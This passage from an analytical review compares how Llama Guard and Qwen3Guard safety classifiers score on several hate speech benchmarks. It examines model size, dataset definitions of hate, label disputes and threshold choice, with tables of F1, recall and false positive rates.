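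In the last step, Meta trained the compressed model to match an 8B model's logits (distillation), which raised F1 on Meta's internal test by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary training. In English, the compressed model had an F1 of 0.904 and a false positive rate of 0.084, both slightly better than the full 1B model's. Meta describes distillation only for the compressed version, so distillation may explain why the smaller model did better.

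The paper's table does not support its claim that the compressed model has a better F1 and false positive rate than the full 1B model in five of the eight languages other than English. The compressed model's F1 is higher in only three of them. Its false positive rate is the same in Italian and Spanish and higher in the other six, including French, where it is 7.2 percent against the full model's 1.2 percent. The Italian figures for the two models match to three decimal places on both measures, which might be a copying error.

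Meta's model card also gives results on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. The compressed model does much worse there, with an F1 of 0.737 and a false positive rate of 15.2 percent, compared with 0.821 and 6.8 percent for the full 1B model and 0.884 and 4.4 percent for the 8B. Compression may therefore reduce accuracy more on borderline messages than the English average suggests, and reclaimed slurs and quoted insults are borderline in much the same way.

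Some developers will have to choose a model size based on their hardware. Jin and colleagues needed 30 gigabytes of graphics memory to run the 8B model, more than a typical desktop card had. Meta lists the model at 14.9 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers, so Jin and colleagues probably used 32-bit numbers. On a phone, the compressed model produces its first token, and therefore its unsafe score, within 2.5 seconds.

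### Differences other than size

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. The 8B model started from Llama 3.1 and the 1B from Llama 3.2, and the 8B was trained on an extra hazard category. Meta doesn't establish that the two models had the same training data. Making the compressed model also involved pruning, rounding and distillation. Its higher English F1 shows that such choices can matter about as much as a modest difference in size.

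The scores could also differ between the models because the 8B model writes a line break before its verdict. Jin and colleagues describe reading the first token for both models. They most likely accounted for the line break, since their precision of 0.98 for the 8B would be hard to achieve by reading the wrong token, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Their results are therefore good evidence about which of Meta's two models to use, but weaker evidence that adding parameters would improve recall for any particular group. Showing that would require training models of several sizes from one family on the same data and testing each on the same posts.

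### Results by hazard

Meta's tables pool the hazards, and Jin and colleagues tested only hate, so neither reveals whether a larger Llama Guard gains more on hate than on, say, weapons or self-harm. The closest substitute is *BELLS-O*, which tested Llama Guard 4 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on the same user messages. It used 100 harmful messages for each of 11 hazards and 300 harmless ones. These are the percentages of harmful messages that each model caught, with Qwen3Guard in its strict mode:

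| Hazard | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 42.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Privacy | 69.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Cyber | 86.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| Physical harm | 87.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Sexual content | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Integrity and quality | 47.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 77.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
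| Illegal activities | 84.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Self-harm | 64.2 | 79.8 | 91.0 |
| Harm to minors | 87.2 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| All harmful messages | 70.4 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| False positive rate | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

(Integrity and quality includes requests such as how to take credit for a colleague's work.)

The two Qwen3Guard models are probably the best size comparison here because they belong to the same family. The larger one has about 13 times as many parameters but caught only 2.2 percentage points more of the harmful messages overall. Almost half of that gain came from self-harm, where it caught 91 percent and the smaller one caught 80 percent. The two were practically equal on hate speech.

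This may still be consistent with the clear gain that Jin and colleagues found between the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard. Their gain came mostly from two target groups, and BELLS-O has only 100 hateful messages, with no breakdown by group. The 95 percent interval for each Qwen model's recall on hate runs from about 77 to 91 percent, so the benchmark could easily miss a difference of a few points. BELLS-O also left out ambiguous messages, and a small model may detect obvious hate well but miss more subtle hate than a larger model would.

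On chatbots' replies, the larger Qwen3Guard's advantage was spread more evenly across hazards. It caught 95.8 percent of harmful replies, compared with 92.8 percent for the smaller model, and its lead on individual hazards ranged from 0 to 5 percentage points. BELLS-O's test of replies includes no hate speech. Most of the hateful messages in BELLS-O are statements rather than requests, and chatbots that answered them tended to agree without adding anything new.

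Llama Guard 4 caught only 42 percent of hate speech, its worst result for any hazard, although it is the largest of the three models. The smallest Qwen3Guard has a twentieth as many parameters and caught about twice as much. NVIDIA's 8B guard, which is also built on a Meta model, caught 83 percent. This is strong evidence that size matters less than how developers trained the model and what policy they taught it.

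Llama Guard 4's result might depend partly on whether the messages are statements or requests. One of BELLS-O's hateful messages claims that wheelchair users are faking their disability and doesn't ask the chatbot for anything. A model trained mainly to spot dangerous requests could miss such a statement. Most social media posts are also statements, so anyone who wants to use Llama Guard 4 on them should test it on such posts first.

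BELLS-O did not include Llama Guard 3, so it can't show whether the 12B model is better or worse than the 8B at detecting hate. Running the 1B and 8B models on its 1,400 messages would take little compute and give a first comparison by hazard, but with 100 messages per hazard, it would detect only large differences. Testing whether the bigger model is better at detecting hate in particular would require several hundred hateful messages, preferably labelled by target group.

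## How results change with the dataset and its definition of hate

Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of about 85 percent on one hate speech dataset and about 56 percent on another. A score may not carry over to a dataset that defines hate differently, contains a different kind of text, or has a different share of hateful items.

Results depend on the share of posts that are hateful, which varies widely between datasets. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, chosen at random within eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, compared with 69 percent of the posts in HateCheck.

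### Llama Guard 3 on four datasets

*PersonaHate* reports results for Llama Guard 3 8B on four datasets. It counts a text as hate if the model assigns it to S10, the hate category. The paper gives neither the prompt nor a threshold on the unsafe score, so the results presumably describe the model's written verdict. These are F1 scores in percent:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detoxify |
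|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBench-Set (written by language models) | 85.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 75.4 |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | 79.7 | 69.3 | 87.5 | 63.5 |
| Davidson (Twitter) | 76.0 | 74.4 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (YouTube, Twitter and Reddit) | 56.2 | 60.8 | 48.0 | 71.8 |

(Detoxify is an older detector of toxic comments. Elsewhere, the paper gives Llama Guard 85.3 on HateBench-Set and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech.)

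The share of hateful items is similar in the first two rows, at 46 percent in HateBench-Set and about 43 percent in this version of HateXplain, so it can't explain the gap between them. The published precision and recall imply that Llama Guard caught 81 percent of the hate in HateBench-Set and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the rest. On HateXplain it caught 89 percent but wrongly flagged 26 percent. Either the model overestimates how hateful real posts are, or HateXplain's annotators were more tolerant.

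On HateBench-Set, the results also vary by the kind of group:

| Category | Share hateful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 54% | 94.7 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Origin | 50% | 93.4 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Disability | 43% | 89.4 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| Gender | 46% | 92.4 | 77.3 | 84.2 |
| Race | 43% | 87.7 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| Sexuality | 38% | 84.4 | 73.0 | 78.3 |

Some of the 11-point F1 gap between religion and sexuality comes from the difference in the share of texts that are hateful. If 54 percent of the texts about sexuality were hateful and the model made errors at the same rates, its F1 on those texts would be about 81. The other 8 or 9 points come from more misses and more false alarms.

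The range is wider for individual groups, from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people. S10 covers hate based on any sexual orientation, so its wording doesn't explain the low score. Llama Guard's training data may have included few examples of hate against straight people.

Origin has the second-highest recall, which is also surprising. Four of its five groups are immigrants, migrant workers, refugees and undocumented people, and S10 does not list immigration status. When Jin and colleagues tested the 8B model, immigrants had the lowest recall of any group.

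### The making of HateBench-Set

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the dataset to test whether hate speech detectors work on text from language models. They took three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones from earlier research on ChatGPT, and applied each to 34 identity groups. Using the models' normal settings, they sent every prompt three times to each of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's older OPT. They repeated this with each of two jailbreak prompts, for a total of 11,016 texts.

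Three of the researchers labelled the texts using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks and "pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person's identity. Two people labelled each text, and the third joined in when they disagreed. After removing 3,178 refusals, they had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 others. Agreement was high overall (0.846 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) but only 0.610 for OPT, whose output was often messy.

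This is a favourable test for Llama Guard. The UN definition is close to S10, although it adds "other identity factor" to its list, and Meta trained Llama Guard to judge what chatbots write.

Even so, a detector's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. Shen and colleagues found that Google's Perspective API had an F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4. One reason is that 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, such as a compliment with a swear word added for emphasis, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues did not test Llama Guard, but a detector's score on these six models may not hold for newer ones.

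### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The corpus in which Llama Guard did worst has no natural boundary between hate and other speech. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it dehumanizes people or calls for genocide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes how a statistical model combines the answers into one continuous score:

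log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k, p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer, and θ is the comment's hate score. The model subtracts three terms from θ: δ for how extreme the question is, α for how reluctant the annotator is to see hate, and τ_k for how hard it is to reach answer k. Because α accounts for reluctance, a reluctant annotator doesn't make a comment look milder than it is.

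Turning this scale into yes-or-no labels requires a cutoff. *PersonaHate* mentions this but doesn't say which cutoff it used. A low cutoff would count many rude or insulting comments as hate, while a high one would count only the most extreme.

The other detectors' results suggest that the labels are broader than most definitions of hate. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score of any model in the paper on HateXplain but the worst of any commercial model on this corpus. Detoxify, which detects toxic language in general, does much better here than on HateXplain. Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard 3 8B was built on, beats Llama Guard on this dataset but on none of the others. After further training on the paper's synthetic data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0, so its size was not what limited its earlier score.

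The decision rule could also have lowered Llama Guard's score. Calls for violence are at the top of the corpus's scale, but Llama Guard may label them as violent crimes (S1) without adding S10. The paper gives no precision or recall for this dataset. An F1 of 55.5 could mean precision of 82 and recall of 42, which would suggest that the model was too lenient by the corpus's standard, or the reverse, which would suggest that it was too strict.

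### A benchmark of demographic bias

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of scores. It combines samples from twelve datasets to test whether models can find biased text and name the groups it targets.

The Llama Guard 3 8B results come from prompting, with no extra training. The prompt contained the benchmark's own policy and ten labelled examples similar to the text being classified. The policy lists nine categories of bias and uses the code S10 for "Safe and Unbiased Text", but the model was trained to use S10 for hate. If it had answered as trained, the benchmark would have counted hateful text as safe. The high scores on hateful posts suggest that this rarely happened.

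| Dataset | What counts as positive | Includes negatives? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Posts that are hateful or offensive towards a group | Yes | 90.1 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written texts that people rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm | Yes | 84.1 |
| ImplicitHate | Hateful posts | No | 80.9 |
| SBIC | Posts about a group that most annotators found offensive | No | 80.0 |
| RedditBias | Biased Reddit comments, mainly stereotypes | Yes | 67.0 |
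| CrowS-Pairs | The more biased sentence in each pair | No | 50.4 |
| StereoSet | Sentences that fit a stereotype | Yes | 35.9 |
| BBQ | Short stories whose ending fits a stereotype | Yes | 16.8 |
| WinoBias | Sentences that link a gender with a stereotypical job | Yes | 0.8 |
| BEC-Pro and Winogender | The same | Yes | 0.0 |

The F1 of 0 at the bottom of the table means that Llama Guard caught none of the positives. A sentence about a nurse who is a woman insults nobody, so the model was right not to flag it under Meta's definition of hate. Models that Majumdar and colleagues trained on part of the same data did very well here, and one of them, DeBERTa-v2-XL, scored 100 on BEC-Pro.

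HateXplain, where the score is highest, contains openly abusive posts, and the benchmark counts the merely offensive ones as positive. *PersonaHate* removed those posts and got an F1 of 79.7 for the same model. Including them raises the share of positives in the full dataset from about 43 to 59 percent. If Llama Guard caught offensive posts as often as hateful ones, the higher share alone would raise its F1 to about 86. The different prompt and the ten examples may account for the rest of the difference.

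Three of the datasets have no negative examples, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. The formula recall = F1 / (2 − F1) gives a recall of 68 percent for ImplicitHate, 67 percent for SBIC and 34 percent for CrowS-Pairs.

A high share of positives can reverse a ranking, as the combined results show. About 70 percent of the texts are biased, so flagging every text would give an F1 of about 82.

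| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 if 10% were biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64% | 19% | 75 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 87 | 23 |

(The last column is a calculation that keeps each model's error rates the same.)

Llama 3.1 8B has a higher F1 than Llama Guard on the benchmark, although it flags three quarters of the unbiased texts. On a platform where bias is rarer, Llama Guard would have the higher F1.

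### Three disputed labels

Three items that these datasets count as positive show what can be at fault when a model's output differs from a label. Suppose Llama Guard, checking only for S10, classified all three as safe.

Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet. It compares people to animals because of their political affiliation, which S10 does not cover. A "safe" verdict from Llama Guard would be correct under Meta's definition and would count as an error in their dataset only because the definitions differ. Such cases can be common, since political hate made up 66 percent of all hate in the German tweets.

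One story in the BBQ dataset is about two students at a party, a Sikh who is there to keep people safe and a Muslim who has come to pick up drunk girls. It concludes that the Muslim probably harassed a woman. The benchmark labels this as biased against a religion, but the conclusion follows from what the story says about one man. In a similar story, an atheist has several wives, and the benchmark labels it unbiased because it fits no historical stereotype. Here the label is wrong, at least for hate detection. BBQ was originally a set of questions for testing models' answers, and its stories don't work well as examples of biased text.

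A sentence in CrowS-Pairs describes Black people as fearless and sexually aggressive. S10 covers this sentence because it attributes a degrading trait to a whole race, so the dataset's label is right and missing it would be an error. Llama Guard caught only about a third of the sentences in that dataset, so it probably misses many like this one.

### Tests under another policy

A model that follows its own policy perfectly will still lose points on a test that uses a different one. Its F1 score therefore reflects both how well it recognises hate and how far the two policies agree. When Shen and colleagues chose detectors for their study, they read the definitions behind the most downloaded ones and kept only the detectors whose definitions matched their own. By that standard, it is unfair to mark Llama Guard down for not flagging insults to furries or Trump voters, as Willats and colleagues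 did in one of their tests.

Companies also have their own policies, however. Willats and colleagues describe changes to the list of protected groups as a current problem for many social media companies. A company that bans abuse of homeless people needs to know whether Llama Guard will detect it, whatever Meta's reasons for leaving them out of S10. *GuardSet-X* (2025) takes this approach, testing guard models against written policies from several domains. The 19 guard models tested had uneven F1 scores across risk categories, and newer models covered more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones.

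Both sides have a point, depending on which policy the prompt contains. If it contains only Meta's categories, the test mainly measures whether Meta's policy suits the company. If it contains the company's policy, the test also measures whether the model can follow new instructions. That is a fair test, because Meta invites developers in the model's documentation to rewrite the categories.

The benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues is a test of the second kind. Their policy lists stereotypes about gender and professions as bias, yet Llama Guard scored 0 on BEC-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger general model, scored 91.5 under the same policy, so the instructions were clear enough for that model to follow. This is further evidence that Llama Guard's training affects its results more than what developers write in the prompt.

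A company can separate the two effects by labelling a few hundred of its own posts twice, once under S10 and once under its own rules. Results that don't match the S10 labels are model errors, while posts that get different labels under the two policies show how much the policies differ.

### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

A low F1 at a fixed threshold can mean that the model can't tell hateful posts from harmless ones. It can also mean that the model ranks them well but the threshold is in the wrong place. These two invented models have the same F1 at a threshold of 0.5:

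| | Scores of hateful posts | Scores of harmless posts | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes model A perfect. Model B can do no better than flag every post.

On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, general language models seem to have model A's problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) asked nine of them the corpus's ten questions about 5,990 comments. The models' combined answers ranked the comments almost as people's answers did (rank correlation 0.916), but the models needed much stronger evidence than people did to agree that a comment was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. In a wider test of 33 models on 70 comments, the more capable models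 tended to identify hate less readily, which fits Gemini's low score on this corpus.

Llama Guard was not among the nine main models, and a single safe-or-unsafe score contains less information than ten answers. A misplaced threshold is therefore a plausible explanation for its 55.5, but nobody has confirmed it.

Random tweets are a harder test of ranking. Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, which is another name for AUPRC. These are their English results in percent:

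| | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| Perspective API | 95.1 | 58.9 | 10.1 |

Much of the drop comes from the smaller share of hateful items among the tweets, because random scores would give about 69 on HateCheck and around 1 on the tweets. But the models also rank the tweets poorly. For the best model in each language or country, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50 percent. Other false alarms included tweets that quoted hate speech to ask about it and replies that made no sense without the tweet they answered.

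Few threshold-free results exist for Llama Guard on hate. Inan and colleagues reported AUPRCs for violence and hate, but only for the first model on Meta's own data. *PersonaHate* and Majumdar and colleagues report only results based on final verdicts, and there seems to be no published AUPRC for Llama Guard 3 on any of the hate datasets in this section.

With little extra work, a researcher could run the model with only S10 in the prompt, save the logit margin for every text, and report the AUPRC together with the F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and at the best threshold, chosen on a separate part of the data.
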